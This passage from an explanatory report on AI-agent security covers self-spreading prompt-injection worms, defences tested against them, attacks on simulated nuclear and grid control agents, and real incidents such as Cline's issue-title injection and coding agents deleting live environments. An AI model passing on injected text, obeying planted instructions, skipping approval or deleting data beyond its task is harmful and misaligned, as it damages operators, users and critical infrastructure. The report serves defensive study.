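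Papadopoulos and colleagues got a much better result from a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves. The warning made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new messages to defeat it. Some warned agents also persuaded compromised ones to delete the malicious text. The two studies used largely different models, warnings and attacks, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Adding a warning takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, but an operator can't know how well it will work on a particular model without testing it.

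Labels that show which messages come from other agents had a similar weakness. Lee and Tiwari found that labels alone reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. When they also told agents never to alter the user's instructions, the rate fell to 3%. However, they wrote these attacks by hand, and an automated search might find ways around both defences.

Zha and Wang wanted to stop the spread without relying on the model's judgement. In their tests, an agent could still save the attack when it was only barred from sending messages, and could still pass it on when it was only barred from writing files. Removing both permissions prevented this, but left the agent unable to do much of its normal work. Their alternative tracks text from untrusted sources. It stops an agent from reloading such text while the agent can take risky actions, and limits what the agent can do after it reads new text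 from outside.

This defence blocked every attack they tried on one of the three platforms. They also proved that it prevents this type of spread, provided that the software checks every relevant read and never loses track of untrusted text. Those conditions may be hard to meet. An email assistant mainly reads and answers strangers' messages, so it would constantly run into the restrictions unless somebody decided which replies were safe.

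### From the laboratory to real networks

How far AgentWorm would spread also depends on how many other agents each one contacts. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round in a network of 40,000 agents. In their projection, an outbreak among agents running MiniMax-M2.5 came close to its peak within eight rounds. Even if operators cleaned up half of the compromised agents each round, 37–58% of the network stayed compromised, depending on which model the agents ran. With one contact per round and the same clean-up, an outbreak with the attack's average success rate died out.

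Nobody has measured the number of contacts across OpenClaw's users, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have to estimate the reproduction number separately for each network. Two agents may be able to exchange messages but rarely do so, or one may read the other's messages and ignore them. Averages can also mislead. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few agents and files did most of the spreading, so isolating those could reduce spread more than protecting agents at random.

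Many systems give attacks a way to spread between agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 10 of 15 academic designs for AI trading systems let agents pass free text to one another. It recommends limiting how many other agents each one can reach.

Real networks also contain distractions. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that agents with a coding task often forgot to pass the message on, while idle agents with no defined role were the easiest to compromise. Agents were also more suspicious when they thought they were on social media. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and couldn't get their messages to spread through its posts, though adding a conventional malicious program produced moderate spread. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempted outbreaks, none very successful.

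Users may also slow these attacks by noticing a strange request to change an agent's settings and stepping in, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower than those on their testbed. This protection is weakest where agents talk mainly to other agents or work overnight with nobody watching.

How far these attacks spread also depends on the mix of models, because some recent ones resist them very well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the self-spreading messages in *Mind Viruses*. Even when researchers planted a message in its own instructions, it refused to pass the message on and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, attacks on simulated groups of 30 agents reached 60–80% of the agents when they ran the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% when they ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

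In the earlier example with two contacts per agent, large outbreaks stopped once about a fifth of agents were immune. With the same success rate but five contacts per agent, as Zhang and colleagues assumed, more than two-thirds of agents would have to be immune to stop large outbreaks.

Neither AgentWorm nor the cross-platform study tested the most robust models of late 2026. If self-copying messages succeeded only 2% of the time, the rate Gray Swan recorded against Claude Opus 5, an outbreak would grow only if each infected agent contacted about 50 others or more. A network of only such models would probably stop the attacks tested so far, unless its agents broadcast widely. But companies that run thousands of agents have a reason to choose cheaper models, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that recent models are not always resistant.

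### Teams that check less

Agents can also let a failure through when nobody is attacking them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

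The teams gave more weight to cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. A small gap on this task did not reliably predict a small gap on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

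Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a problem they were more likely to leave it to someone else. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. The connection was weaker in the news task. Staying within an assigned job is often sensible, but it may leave no agent responsible for a fault that appears only when the parts work together.

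Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought teams with every model back to the level of a single agent.

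All five models came from Anthropic, and the agents cooperated with no attacker among them. Agents that rely on colleagues to deal with faults would probably also rely on them to deal with suspicious messages, but the experiment didn't test this. During an attack, a safety lead might catch a malicious message that the other agents had ignored. It would also be the most useful agent for an attacker to compromise, because it could change every other agent's work.

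## Experiments in simulated control rooms and power grids

The experiments described so far counted an attack as successful when an agent took a forbidden action or passed on a message. In a power station, the harm depends on what that action does to the equipment. Researchers can't safely test this on a working plant, so they connect agents to simulators that calculate how each action would change pressures, temperatures or voltages.

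### A nuclear control room run by AI

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant and gave all five jobs in it to AI agents. A senior operator had final command, two others ran the reactor and the turbine, a field operator made small adjustments, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions. The same model played all five roles in each run.

The simulator tracked six critical safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, carrying heat out of the plant, keeping the cooling circuit intact, keeping the containment building intact, and controlling radioactivity. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost at least one of these functions. Many other tests use a second model to judge whether an agent's text is harmful, which adds that model's mistakes to the result.

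The attacker could write to the team as an outsider, a supposed manager, an equipment supplier or a compromised AI assistant. Each session allowed up to ten turns, and after each turn the attacker received a short summary of what the message had triggered. Major actions needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor. The simulator refused some actions outright, such as disabling a safety system.

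In the first experiment, an AI attacker wrote new messages for each of two models and adapted them as the session went on. Teams running GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions, and teams running Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Impersonating someone in authority worked best, with success rates of 38% and 54%. In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions, word for word, against four models:

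| Model | Sessions lost | Beat only this model | Also beat another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | 9 |

As with other fixed attacks, the range of 8.7% to 12.1% probably understates what a live attacker could do. Lee and colleagues may also have lowered it by keeping only sessions with at least three attacker messages. Almost all successful attacks worked within the first three turns, so this rule may have excluded the quickest ones.

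Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks but better than the other three models in the replay, so neither experiment gives a reliable ranking. All four are small models, and the leading models of late 2026 might do much better.

### Do the models have different weaknesses?

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 beat at least one model and none beat all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities are "nearly disjoint", meaning an attack that beats one model seldom beats another.

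But four models with unrelated weaknesses would produce almost the same result. If each failed independently in 10% of sessions, the chance of at least one failing in a given session would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance of all four failing would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so that would probably not happen even once in 149 sessions.

The overlaps between models are more informative. The four models failed 65 times in total, and 37 of those failures came in sessions that beat only one model. The other 28 came from 13 sessions, which is possible only if 11 sessions beat two models and two sessions beat three. The next table compares these counts with what the models' individual failure rates would produce if their failures were independent, and if they never overlapped:

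| Models beaten by a session | Observed | If independent | If they never overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 | 84 |
| One | 37 | 46 | 65 |
| Two | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The observed counts are much closer to what would be expected if the models failed independently than if they had separate weaknesses. In thirteen sessions, more than one model failed, while independence predicts about nine such sessions. The average correlation between two models' failures was about 0.07. With so few sessions, the extra overlap could easily be due to chance.

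Even the apparent independence may be partly an artefact, because each model faced each session only once and a model can respond differently to the same messages on another run. If the outcomes were mostly due to chance, four runs of a single model would produce nearly the same table. To rule this out, researchers would have to replay the sessions several times on each model. Gray Swan did rerun attacks on their original targets and found far more transfer between models, so the control-room experiment is weak evidence that buying different models gives independent protection.

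Lee and colleagues suggest a panel of different models that must all agree before the plant acts. The panel would have blocked all 50 successful sessions, though Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound. Zero successes in 149 sessions is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker who knew about the panel would look for messages that fooled every member. A single mistaken veto could also delay an emergency response, such as the water injection that operators have to authorise in one simulated scenario, a coolant leak.

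### Why the same defences helped one model and not another

The simulator had ten optional guardrails. Among other things, they checked where a message came from, required two agents to agree on major actions and made agents cite a written procedure. Lee and colleagues switched them on and off in normal operation and during a coolant leak, with and without the safety adviser. The table gives the share of sessions in which the team lost a safety function:

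| Situation | GPT-5.4 mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with adviser | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, with adviser | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

One likely reason for the difference is the format of the agents' messages. The guardrails act only on structured items, such as a formal request to open a valve. Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not check.

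The other reason is that the adviser ran on the same model as the operators, so it couldn't be expected to catch mistakes caused by a weakness they shared. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many impostors' requests that the GPT-5.4 mini adviser vetoed.

Each percentage comes from only 72 sessions, and the attacker wrote new messages every time. With guardrails on in normal operation, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 sessions to one, a change too large to be explained by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's losses rose from 24 to 31, which could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that these defences did little to protect Claude Haiku 4.5, but not that they made it less safe.

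### Earlier attacks on grid models

Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead to decide which power stations to run. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) changed the temperature forecasts fed into demand-forecasting models by at most 4°F (about 2°C). The models' average error rose from under 2% to between 9% and 13%. The attacker didn't need to know a model's internal settings, because false temperatures designed using a substitute model that the researchers had trained themselves also caused errors in the real one.

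In a simulation based on Swiss demand, forecasts that were too low led to power cuts on 27% to 31% of days. But the simulated system had only seven generators and couldn't start another one when demand exceeded the forecast. Real operators update their forecasts during the day and can often get power from neighbouring grids.

One defence against manipulated data is to train the model on it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied this to demand forecasts and had to balance robustness against accuracy on ordinary days. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) applied the idea to grid control, using attacks on AI controllers that had won competitions for running simulated grids.

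### Simulating an action before allowing it

Language models pose a different problem because an attacker can manipulate them through ordinary text. For example, an attacker might tamper with a work order to instruct an agent to switch off a heavily loaded power line. The command would be valid in form, and its wording might not look suspicious.

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, put a gate between the agent and the grid that ignores the wording and calculates the consequences. It works in five steps:

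1. The agent proposes one action from a fixed list: change a generator's output, switch off a line, cut some customers' supply, or do nothing.
2. The gate checks that the command is complete, names real equipment and uses numbers within the allowed range.
3. It applies the action to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid in its current state, and calculates the new flow of power through every line.
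4. It checks the result against set limits. No part of the grid may be cut off, no line or generator may exceed its rating, and the loss of supply must stay within a set amount.
5. If every check passes, the gate sends the command. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the action would break and refers the decision to a person.

With the tampered work order, the command would pass the second step. The third step would show power shifting onto neighbouring lines, and the fourth would reject the command if any of those lines became overloaded.

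Rafy tested the gate on a small standard network with 14 connection points. A random generator stood in for a language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 simulated attacks. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, and the gate let through none. However, the same calculation both decided which actions were unsafe and checked them, so, as Rafy acknowledges, the perfect score shows that the program followed its own rules.

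The more informative test introduced errors into the digital twin. When measurements of demand were off by up to 20% in either direction, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When every line could carry 20% less than the twin assumed, it accepted 30.1%. The measurement errors partly cancelled out because some were too high and others too low, whereas the line ratings were all too high.

Other gates check whether an action is permitted without predicting its consequences. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) gave language models access to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. Software outside the model blocked any action with side effects until an operator approved it. This rule and three others held in all 1,416 runs with four models. Without that software, one of the models carried out the action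 without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. Such a gate reliably makes the agent wait for approval, but it can't stop an operator from approving a bad action.

### When the agent and the gate rely on the same false data

A gate that predicts consequences needs data on the current state of the grid. Operators have few sensors of their own on the local networks that deliver power to homes, so they estimate voltages by combining readings from those sensors with data from solar installations, demand forecasts and records of how the network is wired. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker falsifies the solar data.

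The test used requests to send more solar power into the grid. Extra solar power raises the local voltage, which must stay within 5% of its nominal value. If the true voltage is 4% above nominal, a request that would add 1.5 percentage points is unsafe because it would bring the total to 5.5%. But if false data lowers the estimate to 3.3%, the gate calculates 4.8% and approves the request. An agent that uses the same estimate will probably reach the same conclusion, so their agreement provides no extra assurance.

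Grid software looks for bad data by comparing each reading with an estimate calculated from all the readings. This works poorly where few sensors cover the same spot, because a false reading shifts the estimate too. In Xia's simulated network, typically only about 1% of a false change in a solar unit's reported power showed up as a mismatch between that reading and the estimate, because the estimate shifted by the rest.

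Xia compared several gates under this attack:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected when nothing was falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data check | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Simulation plus a second reading from the solar data | 82% | 18% |
| Simulation plus independent smart meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% |

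A stricter limit didn't solve the problem, because an attacker who knew the margin could stay just inside it. Querying the solar units again also helped little, since the attacker could send the same false reading. The most successful gate read up to four smart meters that the attacker didn't control and added the predicted rise to the voltage they reported. In the example, the total is 5.5% (4% plus 1.5 points), so the gate rejects the request. The gate then carried out part of each remaining request to check whether the voltage changed as predicted. The test deliberately used only requests close to the limit, so the gate would reject fewer safe requests in ordinary use.

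The gate also worked better when it checked the four independent meter readings directly than when Xia mixed them into the overall estimate, where the false solar data largely outweighed them. After Xia tuned both versions to reject similar numbers of safe requests, the one that mixed in the readings approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the one that checked them directly.

An attacker who knew the new design could still get around it. The attacker reported that the solar units were already close to full output, which made the gate underestimate how far the voltage would rise, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia then calculated the rise from the operator's own settings instead of the solar data, which cut that share to 20%.

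Ordinary record-keeping errors caused failures without an attacker. Local networks carry power on three separate circuits, called phases, and the records sometimes list a solar unit on the wrong phase. When they did, the original gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one approved 12%. The smart meters helped less here because the gate used the same records to identify each meter's phase.

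### How agents handled false data

In November 2026, Xia let three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) decide on the requests. The models could read the smart meters but didn't have to. With no gate, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data broke the voltage limit. They did far better than the conventional gate, which approved nearly everything.

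Their caution wasn't fully reliable. A planted note saying that verification wasn't required led Haiku to approve two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading the wrong meters, and Opus approved none. The improved gate would have blocked all three approvals. The agents also released only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could have released safely. The attackers in this part of the study didn't adapt to the agents' habits, so these results may be optimistic.

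False information that spreads between agents doesn't always lead to unsafe actions. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated one agent that forecast demand, a second that estimated voltages and a third that controlled batteries and solar output. They introduced 257 errors into the first two agents' messages. The errors spread into the third agent's messages, but only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions began with the third agent's own mistakes, including a scaling error that pushed the voltage to 6.7% above nominal.

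The two results may differ largely because Xia's attacker chose false data to get a particular request approved, while the errors in Bahi and Masrur's study weren't designed to cause the most harm. *GridAnchor* also includes a checking system that kept voltages within limits on the test days but mostly missed out-of-date messages that were still consistent with one another.

None of these grid experiments showed one bad decision growing into a large blackout. Xia simulated a single local network, and Rafy's calculations left out cascades. A slightly high voltage can damage equipment over time but wouldn't normally cut off anyone's power. A common-mode failure is easier to imagine, because many networks get data through the same solar companies' cloud services. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in three large vendors' products, some of which could let an attacker take over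 fleets of solar equipment. False data from one vendor could mislead several grid operators at once, even if their agents ran on different models.

### What the simulations leave out

More realistic tests may come from the US government. In April 2026 the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed for running attacks on AI models that energy companies upload, according to SC Media's *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed*. Its successor, Stormbreaker, followed in July and tests language models and agents. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. One changes a single part of a system at a time, such as its instructions or tools, and the other makes a task harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no test results.

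Even a good test of an agent is weak evidence about the equipment around it. Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract text simulator, and losing a safety function in it isn't the same as a meltdown. Some commands would have no lasting effect on a real plant. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as attackers of industrial controllers, notes that a controller's own program may overwrite a value the agent has changed.

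Real plants also have layers of protection that don't depend on an AI model. An attacker or an ordinary fault could defeat any of them, but not equally easily:

| Protection | What it does | How an attacker could defeat it | How an ordinary fault could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Disconnects a line or machine when its own readings show danger | Changing its settings, if it is on a reachable network | Wrong settings or a broken sensor |
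| Physical interlock | Makes a dangerous combination of actions impossible | Usually only with access to the site, unless it runs on software | Wear, or a bypass that staff forget to remove after maintenance |
| Trained staff | Notice that something is wrong and step in | False readings, impersonation or a flood of alarms | A broken sensor, tiredness or too many false alarms |
| Manual operation | Keeps the service going without the computers | Hitting many sites at once or damaging equipment | Too few staff, lost skills or failed phone networks |

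Attackers have reached some of these layers without AI. *PLCBench* cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as attacks that compromised industrial control or protection functions. Triton targeted a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as evidence that hackers can cause physical effects. In 2015, Ukrainian staff restored power within hours by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

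Another limitation of relays is that they protect equipment, not the supply of electricity. Even a relay that works correctly can contribute to a cascading failure, because disconnecting an overloaded line may save that line but shifts its power to other lines, which can then overload.

Layers of protection, like spare machines, add little if they share a weakness. One falsified sensor reading could mislead both an automatic shutdown system and the operators watching a screen. An interlock that responds directly to pressure avoids this problem.

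Over time, staff who rely on AI may also lose the skills to run equipment without it, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from US, Australian and allied agencies. The guidance recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and deciding in advance how badly an AI system must perform before staff switch it off. It also notes that language models typically run on business networks, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. Where this is so, an attacker who fooled a language model would still have to get into the control network.

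Manual operation is most useful when a failure stays in one place. A utility might have enough trained people to run three substations by hand for a day. If the same fault disabled the controls at 50 substations, most would have to wait for a crew, and neighbouring utilities could send crews only if they weren't dealing with the same fault.

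## Incidents in software and cloud systems that use AI agents

Software and cloud companies already give AI agents access to live systems, so the agents' failures can provide evidence that simulators can't. Some agents have done damage with no attacker involved, and attackers have used others to gain access to systems.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in parts of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on cloud services. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system. According to The Decoder's summary of an account from four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

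Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon's public reply didn't deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, so the two accounts differ mainly over what to call the cause.

The outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. Few other services are likely to depend on such a tool, which may be why the failure didn't cascade. An AWS outage in December 2021 spread much further, though no AI agent was involved. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program meant to make the network more reliable caused many systems to behave unexpectedly. The resulting surge of activity cut customers off from cloud services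 and disrupted Netflix and Disney's parks, among others.

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check what the engineers asked Kiro to do or how they restored the service.

The Financial Times described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

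### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the longest, which Amazon blamed on a faulty software deployment, customers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their account details for nearly six hours. Another outage, on 2 March, showed shoppers the wrong delivery times and reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*).

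The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting.

Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, the tool's only role was to give an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, which the engineer followed. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error do more damage than it should have. So even by Amazon's account, an AI tool's mistake reached a live system because a person trusted it.

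Reports of what Amazon changed also conflict. The Financial Times wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. According to NDTV, internal documents that Business Insider obtained describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. Amazon's denial and the documents could both be true if the reviews applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

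### The AI's fault or the operator's

Amazon argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the Cost Explorer outage with the same permissions. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Gizmodo. But the outage required both the permissions and Kiro's choice to delete the environment. An engineer with the same access might have chosen a less drastic repair, in which case the overly broad permissions would have done no harm.

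Other deletions have had the same two causes: the agent had enough access to delete the data, and it used that access to do so when it did not have to. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season, and the backup also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

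Limiting an agent's permissions is the more dependable fix, because a company can enforce a limit but can't guarantee the agent's judgement. Nagaraj and Lee reached a similar conclusion about irreversible harm. The agent is still partly to blame, because companies give it access expecting it to act sensibly, and it is much less useful if somebody has to anticipate every destructive action it might take.

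Risk estimates depend more on whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. To check this, outsiders would need incident rates for changes of similar difficulty made with and without AI. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the user rather than the tool.

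Staffing is another possible cause. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes this. The newsletter Last Week in AWS pointed out that peer review needs the kind of people Amazon had been laying off.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is a coding agent that developers add to their editor or run from a command line. On 21 December 2025, its team set up an automated helper, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read the problem reports that users post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the helper could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that an attacker could therefore hide instructions in a report's title and get the helper to carry them out.

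The helper had no permission to publish software. But it shared temporary storage with the automated job that built Cline's nightly test releases, and that job held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the helper could plant files in the shared storage, wait for the nightly job to load them, and then steal the credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. After getting no useful answer, he published *Clinejection* on 9 February, in which he describes several further attempts to reach the company. Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on,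 and Cline replied that it had already replaced everything.

On 17 February somebody used the old token to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal-agent program from the AgentWorm tests. Cline reported that the release contained no malicious code and exposed no user data. Cline's editor extensions, which had about five million installs, were not affected because Cline had replaced their credentials correctly.

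A security company's monitoring flagged the tampered release 14 minutes after it appeared, going by the times in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the token.

It isn't clear how many computers installed the tampered release. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives an often-repeated figure in its title. The program had about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours if they were spread evenly. But automated systems can download the same package many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of machines. The release also went out at night in the United States, when fewer developers there would have been working.

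The attacker's route is also slightly uncertain. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had already tampered with the shared storage. He thought the AI helper was the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify the malicious report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes more confidently that the attacker found Khan's test code before Khan published his findings, and used the code against Cline.

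Khan tested the first step in a copy of Cline's project. The helper ran his planted code every time, but Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made. The attack worked even though the helper was using Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition. It probably worked partly because his instruction looked like a routine set-up step, as the malicious add-ons did in the AgentWorm tests.

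Either a model that resisted the instruction or a helper that couldn't run commands would have closed this route. Cline put most of the blame on its own set-up, and compared giving the helper command access to giving every GitHub user the same access. It has since removed the helper, stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

### Worms in software packages

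Developers build programs from packages that other people have written, so one compromised package can reach everyone who installs it. A worm can automate this by searching a developer's computer for credentials, using them to add itself to the packages that developer publishes, and running again on the computers of people who install those packages. The Shai-Hulud worm spread this way in 2025 without having to fool an AI model.

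Two worms of 2026 also targeted AI coding tools. SANDWORM_MODE appeared in February, in at least 19 packages, some of which impersonated Claude Code and OpenClaw. Miasma followed in late May. The table separates the parts of each attack, based on CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) and SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*:

| Part of the attack | SANDWORM_MODE | Miasma |
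|---|---|---|
| Reaching new packages and projects | Stolen credentials | Stolen credentials |
| Starting on a new computer | Ran when a program loaded the package | In packages, ran during installation. In GitHub projects, used four automatic settings and one instruction to an AI model |
| Stealing more credentials | Ordinary searches, plus hidden instructions to AI assistants | Ordinary searches |

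Both worms would have spread even if nobody could fool an AI model. SANDWORM_MODE searched for passwords and keys itself, as well as using prompt injection to make AI assistants hand them over. All but one of Miasma's triggers relied on settings that run a program when a developer opens or tests a project. The other was a written instruction for the model in the Cursor editor to run the malicious file.

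Unlike the laboratory worms Morris II and AgentWorm, these worms therefore did not need models to pass the attack on. Their reproduction numbers depended mainly on how many packages and projects each stolen credential could be used to change. More robust models would have lowered those numbers only slightly. Credentials that expired quickly, or that worked for only one package, would probably have lowered them more.

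AI coding tools can also make a worm harder to detect. CrowdStrike, a security company, studied 14 of SANDWORM_MODE's behaviours and found that only nine produced any detectable signal and only two were distinctive enough to justify an alert to customers. Coding assistants and release systems routinely run commands, edit settings and publish packages, so the worm's activity looked much like theirs. CrowdStrike sells attack-detection tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate their limits.

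npm and GitHub stopped SANDWORM_MODE. According to Field Effect, they removed the malicious packages and related infrastructure after researchers reported them. One package lacked its malicious component, so SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* suggests that the attackers may have released the worm too early. If so, its small reach is a poor guide to what a finished version could do.

By early June, Miasma had compromised 32 of Red Hat's npm packages and 57 others, according to Dataminr. SafeDep found 123 affected GitHub projects and considered this a minimum because the search covered only part of the site. Five projects belonging to one developer received the same malicious change within 49 seconds.

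On 5 June GitHub responded to a worm by disabling 73 of Microsoft's projects in 105 seconds. Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but its summary wrongly gives 105 seconds as the time the worm took to hit the projects. Hyrax also presents AI coding agents as the entry point, but SafeDep thought the evidence pointed to a stolen token and said it hadn't confirmed how the attackers first got in.

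Shared platforms made both the spread and the response easier. Because the projects were all on GitHub, Miasma could reach many of them, and GitHub could disable dozens within two minutes. But on 9 June an unknown person published what was claimed to be the full Miasma toolkit, with support for attacking 15 coding agents. This could let other people release new malicious packages after earlier ones are removed.

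### Attacks on coding tools in autumn 2026

Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account, and Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how the extension, once loaded, gathered information about the computer and tried to set up remote access. The remote access failed on most machines because it needed an administrator's permission.

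Cursor removed the extension, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and replaced its keys. By 2 November neither company had explained how the attacker got in. An Anthropic employee said that nobody had compromised its systems, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the file. The attack exploited trust in a popular AI product but didn't involve fooling a model.

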